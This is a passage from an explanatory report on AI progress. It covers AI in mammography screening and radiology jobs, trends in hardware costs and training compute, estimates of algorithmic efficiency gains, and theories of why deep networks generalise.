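A larger German study, PRAIM, tested a different system, but without random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which included 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the system.

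Vara's software tags more than half of all mammograms as normal. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judges one of these unsuspicious, an alert shows the suspicious area and prompts a second look. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts were right. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

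The 119 radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the software. Some used it to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because that viewer had better tools for difficult cases. This put more of the suspicious mammograms in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to give the most weight to mammograms that were equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the software's tag.

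| Per 1,000 women | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raises the gain in cancers found from about 8% to 17.6%. For recalls it reverses the result, from clearly more with AI to slightly fewer. The method passed the researchers' two checks, one using simulations and the other a made-up treatment that should have had no effect. The correction is reasonable, but readers have to trust that it captured every reason a radiologist had for switching viewers. MASAI needed no such correction. Both studies found more cancers with AI, which is reassuring. In Germany, though, about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and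 may never do so, and the small increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. In Sweden, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

Radiologists in PRAIM typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram the software tagged as normal and 30 seconds on an untagged one, though the study did not measure how much work the software saved. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group.

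### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In November 2016, the month Gulshan and colleagues published their test, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, or until November 2026.

Hospitals did not follow the advice. *The algorithm will see you now* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015, making radiology the country's second-best-paid medical specialty. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' census for 2024 found a 29% shortfall of radiologists and forecast that it would reach 39% by 2029.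 *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that several countries struggle to maintain double reading of mammograms because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is defensible, since networks matched or beat individual radiologists on mammograms within the ten years. His advice about training was wrong, and a country that had followed it would now have a worse shortage of radiologists.

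One explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, timed radiologists at Canadian hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also plan scans, carry out procedures, supervise trainees and advise other doctors. If software cut all image reading by 44%, as it did for screening mammograms in Sweden, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time. A service that needed 100 radiologists would then need 84, but with a shortage like Britain's it would have only 71. This rough estimate is probably generous, because most scans do not have a second reading that a hospital can drop.

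The trade site AuntMinnie quotes Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher on another Swedish study, as saying that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in screening mammography. He was referring to the task of reading mammograms rather than a radiologist's whole job. In that study, software replaced one of two radiologists, and the other still read every mammogram.

Demand for scans has also grown. Eisemann and colleagues point out that guidelines now recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies, which adds work in countries such as Germany that used to screen only women aged 50 to 69. Mousa adds that cheaper and faster reading can itself increase demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read scans much faster, and doctors ordered more of them.

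Rules and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. A binding German guideline requires two radiologists to read each screening mammogram, and American law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every one. A hospital that let software clear patients without a doctor would have to settle who pays when the software misses a tumour. But in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed IDx-DR, a program for diabetic eye disease, to give a screening result without a doctor reading the image.

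Networks can also perform worse at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% from the other. The network scored an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Networks could tell the first two systems apart almost perfectly from the images, and ranking every X-ray from the system with more pneumonia above every X-ray from the other gave an AUC of 0.86. The network could therefore have achieved much of its 0.93 by recognising the hospital system.

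Developers know about this problem, but it persists. Researchers tried Google's mammography system on 9,266 current cases at 12 British sites, without letting the results affect anyone's care. The images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. This is a small fix, but each hospital has to find out whether it needs one, and someone has to keep checking.

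These explanations work together, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Regulation probably explains less than people often suppose, because until recently no software could have done a radiologist's whole job. Mousa counts more than 700 radiology programs cleared for sale in the United States, and most look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan. A radiologist who reads a chest scan for pneumonia must also notice an unexpected tumour or a broken rib. To cover that work, a hospital would need many narrow programs and still need someone to look for everything else.

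### General-purpose models and radiologists

Multimodal models could remove that limit, because they accept any image and can describe whatever they find. In 2025, Datta and colleagues gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists, trainees and general-purpose models for *Radiology's Last Exam*. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Later that year, the researchers reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51%. Its three-case lead over the trainees could be chance, but the rise from 30% to 51% within months is less likely to be.

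Models already outperformed trainee radiologists on easier tasks. *ReXVQA* (2025) used multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training, answered 84% correctly, compared with 77% for the best of three trainees. Choosing from a short list of answers is much easier than making a diagnosis without one, and the trainees had not finished their education.

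Models may also score well on medical image questions without relying much on the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft team removed the images from questions based on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from about 81% to 68%, so it still answered most of the questions correctly from the text alone.

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since made large gains on other visual tests, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do with a scan. An exam of difficult diagnoses also leaves out healthy patients. In Swedish screening, more than 99% of the women had no detected cancer, and a model that reported disease in a tenth of their mammograms would create more work than it saved, however well it did on the hard cases.

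## Hardware prices and their share in the gains

Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw video game graphics. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few fast processing units, while a GPU has hundreds of small ones that work side by side. This design also suits the arithmetic of neural networks.

Researchers took several years to make use of this. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues trained a convolutional network about four times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, but programmers still had to express their calculations as graphics operations. That changed in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, software for writing general programs that run on its GPUs. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported that GPUs ran up to 70 times as fast as a CPU and cut the time to train a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day.

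Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, the group behind the winning traffic sign networks, showed that the extra speed could also improve accuracy. In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they trained a plain network, without convolution, by ordinary back-propagation. It misread only 35 of the 10,000 digits in a standard test, a record at the time. They credited large networks, many artificially distorted training images, and graphics cards fast enough to process them. Their convolutional networks of 2011 ran 60 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU and won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012.

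### What AlexNet cost to train

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each. The network did not fit in one card's memory, so he split it across both. Training went through the 1.2 million photographs 90 times and took five to six days. On a CPU 60 times slower, each training run would have taken about eleven months.

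The amount of computation follows from the design. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use the rule that working backwards through a network takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it forwards:

training computation = 3 × FLOP per image × number of images × number of passes

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion of them to process an image, and training on an image takes about three times as many. It trained on 1.2 million images 90 times each, so training took about 3 × 1.43 billion × 1.2 million × 90, or 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The two cards could have done about three times as much during training at their theoretical top speed, and running at a third of top speed is normal.

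This rough cost estimate assumes that the owner keeps each machine busy for three years, that the 2012 computer draws 700 watts and the modern one 1,000, and that electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The modern chip is Nvidia's H100, which cost $26,000 in 2025 according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the estimate again assumes that it achieves a third of that.

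| | Two GTX 580s, 2012 | One H100, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5.5 days | 24 minutes |
| Share of the chips' price | $5 | $0.40 |
| Electricity | $11 | $0.05 |
| Total | about $16 | about $0.45 |

Someone who rented the H100 at $3 an hour would pay about $1.20. The modern figures are somewhat optimistic because AlexNet is too small to use an H100 fully. They are also based on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 32-bit numbers used in 2012 but good enough for most training. But $16 understates what the contest result cost in 2012, since the team's best entry averaged seven networks and Krizhevsky had spent months on trial runs.

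The hardware part of the cost fell only about twelvefold in 13 years, because Krizhevsky used cheap consumer cards, while the H100 is a data-centre product with a high profit margin. GPUs had already made the experiment affordable for a student by 2012. A small university group needed them to win the contest, but a rich company could perhaps have trained such a network without them, since Google trained a large network on 16,000 CPU cores that same year.

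### Computing speed per dollar

Epoch AI compiled data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to measure price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys. According to a summary by the cloud company Hyperbolic, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs, and every 2.07 years among those common in machine-learning research. Asya Bergal's 2019 estimate of the doubling time, also for GPUs, was 4.4 years. The estimates evidently depend a good deal on which cards and prices are used.

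For the years since 2023, Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by their total price, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. This ratio grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years.

Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. An analyst who fitted a trend in mid-2024 would have expected almost no improvement, and one who looked only at the following 18 months would expect far too much.

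| Chip, last quarter of 2025 | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) | Sales, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | $15.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 | $32.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 |

The price comparison favours Amazon's and Google's chips over Nvidia's. Amazon and Google design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. All the speeds come from specification sheets, and real programs run slower. Epoch AI also has to estimate the number of chips sold from companies' revenue. The purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes the same omission in its own chart.

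Computation has become cheaper even though chips have become more expensive. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much speed.

Prices moved in both directions in 2025 and 2026. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Amazon cut the rental price of its H100 machines by up to 44% in June 2025, but in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving machines with eight H200s by about 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025, as manufacturers shifted production to the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still describes demand as exceeding supply. In a shortage, sellers can keep part of the benefit of a faster chip by charging more for it, so the 49%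 trend, which ends in 2025, may not have held in 2026.

### Larger budgets

The computation in a training run is the product of two quantities:

training computation = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The equation is true by definition, and it separates the chip industry's contribution from that of developers' budgets. When both grow, their growth factors multiply.

The computation used to train AI models has grown by an average of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Most of the 2010 vision networks in a list by Epoch AI took between 3.5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train, and AlexNet took hundreds of times as much. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet.

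Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth rates for both sides of the equation. The rates don't all cover the same years, so the sum is only approximate.

| | Growth in one year | Growth in three years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 3.3× |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5× | 43× |
| The two multiplied | 5.2× | 142× |
| Training computation, as measured | 5× | 125× |

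The product is close to the measured growth. With a fixed budget, a developer would have only 3.3 times as much computation after three years. With a growing budget and no improvement in chips, the developer would have 43 times as much. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to compare their shares is by logarithms:

share of cheaper chips = ln 1.49 / (ln 1.49 + ln 3.5) = 0.40 / 1.65 ≈ 24%

Epoch AI's interval for price-performance growth runs from 36% to 66% a year, which would put the share of recent growth in training computation that comes from better price-performance between about 20% and 29%. Larger budgets therefore account for roughly three-quarters of that growth. The popular explanation that chips became cheap fits the field's start better than its later development.

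A developer with a larger budget can buy more chips or use them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the number of chips has probably been the most important factor in the growth of training computation since 2018. It explains 40% of that growth among the ten largest models at any time, and 48% among the five largest. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers could wait and start with better chips and methods. Frontier models would reach that limit around 2027, and growth would then slow unless developers bought chips even faster.

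Chip supply sets another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold. If both rates continued, the share of newly sold chips needed for the largest run would double every year. That could continue for a while, since one run uses a small part of the world's chips, but not indefinitely.

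Budgets have kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals presumably cover serving customers as well as training. Paying customers and investors now fund this growth. A forecast based on hardware prices alone leaves out the growth in spending, which has mattered more than the prices.

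### Matching AlexNet with less computation

The equation gives the amount of computation a developer can afford, but not the amount a network needs to reach a given score. The amount needed has fallen as researchers have found better designs and training methods, a trend known as algorithmic progress.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation different networks needed to reach the same score. They trained public versions of well-known designs on ImageNet until each reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of their own copy of AlexNet. They calculated the training computation by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

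| Design | Computation saved, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× |
| MobileNet, version 1 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 44× |

EfficientNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, because it needed half as much per pass and 22 times fewer passes. Over seven years, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given about an elevenfold saving over the same period. In the cost estimate above, the 44-fold saving would lower the price of AlexNet's accuracy from about 45 cents to about one cent.

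The exact number depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and the saving would have been 30-fold if Krizhevsky had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the newer networks' step size during training, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient.

A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. Nobody knows how much computation the hand-designed systems of 2011 would have needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, or whether they could have reached it at all. The 44-fold saving measures only how much less computation later systems needed to match that accuracy.

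Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with an OpenAI estimate that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying this by the 25-fold efficiency gain available in 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective" computation. They rightly call this part speculative. The 300,000-fold increase ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used most of its computation to generate its own training data by playing games, and Epoch AI excludes that program from its trend as an outlier.

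Training costs in dollars can fall much faster than either trend suggests. Hernandez and Brown cite DAWNBench, a contest to train a network to roughly ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet as cheaply as possible. Within a year, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 for the organisers' starting entry to $12.60 for the best entry. Some of the saving came from better algorithms, but contestants also found cheaper cloud services and kept their chips busier. Counting only FLOP leaves out those last two savings.

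### Dividing the credit on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to know how much of the rise in accuracy came from algorithms, computation and data. Instead of retraining networks, they collected the published results of 124 vision models on ImageNet. They then fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on "effective" computation and "effective" data. For computation, the formula is:

effective computation (as a logarithm) = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

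In this formula, the year stands for better algorithms, and a year of progress had the same effect as multiplying computation by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. After repeating the fit on many random samples of the models, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithms halved the necessary computation every nine months on average, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the necessary computation about 650-fold, and halving every 25 months reduces it about tenfold. The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured is well within the range this interval implies.

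Dividing the credit takes another step, because the effect of one improvement depends on the others. Suppose an old network gets 60% of photographs right. A better algorithm alone would raise this to 70%, more computation alone to 66%, and both together to 80%. If the algorithm comes first, each adds 10 points. If computation comes first, it adds 6 points and the algorithm adds 14. Erdil and Besiroglu average each improvement's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In this example, the algorithm gets 12 points and computation gets 8, or 60% and 40% of the credit.

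| Change | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large Google network of 2022 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

The row from AlexNet to ResNet-50 covers the years in which networks caught up with Karpathy on ImageNet. Better algorithms account for most of the difference between the two networks, and more data accounts for none of it, because both trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. This weakens the claim that fast hardware and large datasets produced the gains, at least after 2012. Hardware and data made AlexNet possible, but researchers then had to find better ways of using them. After 2015, computation and data became more important.

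These percentages are less certain than they look. The formula counts any year-to-year improvement other than more computation and data as algorithmic progress, even if it came from careful tuning. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year.

The estimated rate also depends on the accuracy target. By the same formula, the computation needed for 60% top-1 accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Better algorithms save comparatively little on an easy target, because an early network could also reach it by using more computation. An early network might never reach a hard target, however much computation it used, which makes the estimated saving almost meaningless.

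Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Some of this money paid for larger training runs, and some paid for the researchers and experiments that produced better algorithms. If budgets had stayed at the 2012 level, algorithmic progress would probably have been slower too.

### Savings that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that an algorithm saves the same fraction of computation in training runs of any size. For example, a design that needs a tenth of the computation in a small run should also need a tenth in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on language models, which predict the next piece of a text.

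Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small network one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but the components together saved only a factor of 7.9 because some of their effects overlap.

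Their proposed explanation is that the largest savings in computation appear only in large training runs. Before 2017, the leading language networks were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Transformers, which process all the words of a training text at once, then replaced them. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter level, which takes larger training runs. Extending the curves to a typical 2017 training run gives a 77-fold saving.

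Gundlach and colleagues account for a roughly 3,360-fold saving in compute from better algorithms, for training runs of the size used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers (352-fold) and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data (3.7-fold). In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving may be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give. Whether algorithms or hardware improved faster therefore depends on the size of the training run.

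This is why the credit is hard to divide. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but it saves more computation each year as training runs grow. A trend fitted to calendar years would therefore show steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything since. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without the additional computation, which would have achieved much less with earlier architectures, so any percentage split between the two is a convention.

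The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM. But they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so the growth is zero when an ordinary transformer is the baseline.

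The main reason for caution is that the experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the estimated savings at 2023 scale come from extending curves across several orders of magnitude. Someone who tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as researchers have tuned transformers might also find a smaller gap. The argument for vision is less direct, but Erdil and Besiroglu report a suggestive case. Karpathy took a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and more than halved its error with modern techniques, without adding data or computation. A miniature transformer with the same amount of computation performed badly, though transformers later did very well on ImageNet.

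*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also estimated progress, but by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, so that models that had never taken the same test could be compared. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and more on easier ones. In three families of Meta models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, capability rose by 0.297 points a year more than the growth in computation explained. By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

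The result depends heavily on the first number. Across the three families, the estimates range from no saving to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that a new algorithm saves the same proportion at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, this assumption is wrong for the most important change of the period.

| | What they measured | Computation saved per year |
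|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Vision, matching AlexNet | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision, 124 published models | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, relative to LSTMs, at growing scale | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, leading models | 6× (1× to 50×) |

Averaging these rates would be misleading because they measure different things. The study by Hernandez and Brown is the best guide to how much compute it takes to repeat an old result. Estimates for the newest models are too uncertain to show whether better algorithms have contributed more than larger budgets.

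### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that hardware also influences which algorithms researchers pursue. An idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. CPUs were bad at the parallel arithmetic that training needs, so many researchers concluded that neural networks themselves were a poor idea. Hooker cites a network that Google trained on 16,000 CPU cores in 2012. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

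AlexNet fits this account well. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that its structure closely resembles that of LeNet, a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had developed by the 1990s. The textbook credits AlexNet's improvements to dropout and the rectified linear unit, but it also attributes researchers' slow adoption of such networks to the lack of efficient computing tools. Writing the software for AlexNet took months in 2012, while a programmer can now do it in about a dozen lines of code.

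Designers also adapt their ideas to the chips they have. Hernandez and Brown quote the designers of GoogLeNet, who had theoretical reasons to prefer sparse networks, in which most possible connections are missing. GPUs work best on full tables of numbers, so the designers looked for a structure that kept some of the benefit of sparseness while using full tables. Hooker's example of an idea that lost out is the capsule network, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks that Hinton championed. Its operations run poorly on existing chips.

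The argument is difficult to test because researchers rarely publish tests of abandoned ideas on better hardware. GPUs also speed up other methods that rely on matrix arithmetic, including some that competed with neural networks before 2012, so the chips alone do not explain why neural networks won. But Hooker's concern has become more pressing as companies design chips for today's networks. A researcher whose idea does not suit these chips must now compete with methods that have both the fastest hardware and the largest budgets.

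Her argument also complicates the estimates of algorithmic progress, which measure the number of operations but not how quickly a chip performs them. An LSTM must process words one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle, while a transformer can keep thousands of processing units busy. The savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured exclude this advantage. The transformer's lead was probably larger when measured in hours and dollars, and part of it came from its fit with chips that engineers first designed for games.

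## What theory explains and what it does not

Classical bounds limit a model's error on new data to its error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity. Without constants and logarithms, the penalty is:

penalty ≈ √(capacity / number of training examples)

Capacity measures how flexible a model is. The best-known measure, the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), is the largest number of examples the model can sort into two classes in every possible way. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least as large as its number of parameters. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and trained on about 1.2 million photographs. The penalty is therefore √50, or about 7 (700%), so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. AlexNet would have needed about 24 billion photographs to bring the penalty down to five percentage points.

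One possible reply is that a network doesn't use all its flexibility. Convolution or the training procedure might confine it to a small set of simple rules, which would make its real capacity far lower than you would expect from its number of parameters. Researchers, most of them at Google, tested this idea in 2016.

### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained ordinary networks on these labels without changing any settings. Because the labels were now unrelated to the pictures, a network could only memorise them.

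| Network | Parameters | New pictures right after training on true labels | Training pictures right with random labels | New pictures right after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (the GoogLeNet family) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
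| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks memorised almost all the random labels, and took only a little longer than they did to learn the true ones. They could also memorise labels for images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million labels assigned at random from 1,000 categories.

The small Inception network did 14 points worse on new pictures than on its training pictures when trained with true labels, and 90 points worse when trained with random labels. The design, the number of parameters and the training procedure were the same in both cases, so no measure based only on these can explain the difference. This rules out the VC dimension and several more refined measures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the reply about unused flexibility also fails. If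 the networks could in effect produce only simple rules, they would have made many errors on the randomly labelled training pictures.

Another candidate was regularisation, the techniques engineers use to discourage memorising. These include dropout, weight decay (which keeps parameters small) and training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures. When Zhang and colleagues turned all of them off, Inception's top-1 accuracy on new ImageNet photographs fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, a large drop but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation therefore improves generalisation but is not its main source.

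In the table, the fully connected networks also fit the training pictures perfectly, but they got only about half of the new pictures right. A good theory therefore has to explain why a convolutional design helps so much, as well as why true labels differ from random ones.

### Double descent

Statisticians had long taught that error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, and one with too many also fits the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall in this error, which often occurs as a model grows beyond the size needed to fit every training example. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then studied this "double descent" in deep networks.

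*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reproduces it by fitting a sum of polynomials to noisy points. With fewer polynomials than points, one curve fits best, and its error on new points follows the U. When the numbers are equal, the only curve through all the points swings wildly between them because it has to follow the noise. With more polynomials than points, infinitely many curves pass through every point. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure for reducing the error, finds the one with the smallest coefficients if it starts from zero.

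Small coefficients favour simple curves because the high-degree polynomials have a smaller average size, and so need larger coefficients to have the same effect. Suppose a strong term has the value 1 at some point, a weak term has the value 0.2, and their weighted sum must equal 1. Using the weak term alone would require a coefficient of 5. The pair of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares is 0.96 for the strong term and 0.19 for the weak one, so the strong term contributes 96% of the total. In the same way, the low-degree polynomials make up most of the fitted curve, and the others add small corrections near the noisy points.

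Researchers call this benign overfitting because the model fits the noise but still predicts well. Lavie and colleagues point out that overfitting can also make predictions moderately worse or ruin them, as it does at the peak between the two descents.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back to at least 1989, and notes that Belkin's group also found it outside neural networks, in random forests, which combine many decision trees. Wilson adds that many large language models do not have more parameters than training data. The puzzle of having more parameters than examples therefore mainly concerns networks like AlexNet.

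### Bounds that hold for every network at once

After the random-label experiment, theorists tried to replace the number of parameters with better measures of capacity, such as the size of the trained weights. Most of the resulting bounds still relied on uniform convergence, which means that they limit the gap between training and test error for every network in some set at once. The bound must therefore be at least as large as the worst gap in the set. If the set includes a network that has memorised its training pictures and is wrong about everything else, the bound has to allow for a gap of 100%, even if training would never produce that network.

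Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this weakness may be fundamental. A related thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), found that such bounds can fail to reflect that networks generalise better when they train on more examples. Researchers could still use a bound that is too large by a constant factor to tell which of two networks is better or how much more data would help, but they can't trust a bound that misses the effect of more data for either purpose.

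### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Networks become easier to analyse if each layer has infinitely many units. With the usual starting values, training then moves each parameter so little that the output changes almost exactly in proportion:

output after training ≈ output at the start + sum of (slope × change) over all parameters

A slope measures how strongly the output for one picture responds to one parameter. Because the parameters barely move, the slopes stay at their starting values. Suppose a network has two parameters, with slopes of (1, 2) for picture A, (2, 1) for picture B and (−2, 1) for picture C. To raise the output for A, training moves the parameters by a tenth of A's slopes, or (0.1, 0.2). The output rises by 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, but does not change for C.

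Multiplying the slopes of two pictures and adding up the results gives 4 for A and B and 0 for A and C. This measure of similarity is called a kernel. The trained network labels a new picture by combining the labels of the training pictures, weighted according to their similarity to it. Statisticians knew how to analyse such kernel methods long before AlexNet, so theorists can calculate what a very wide network will predict after training and its average error, if they know enough about the data. The calculations reproduce double descent and show how a network's design determines which patterns it learns easily.

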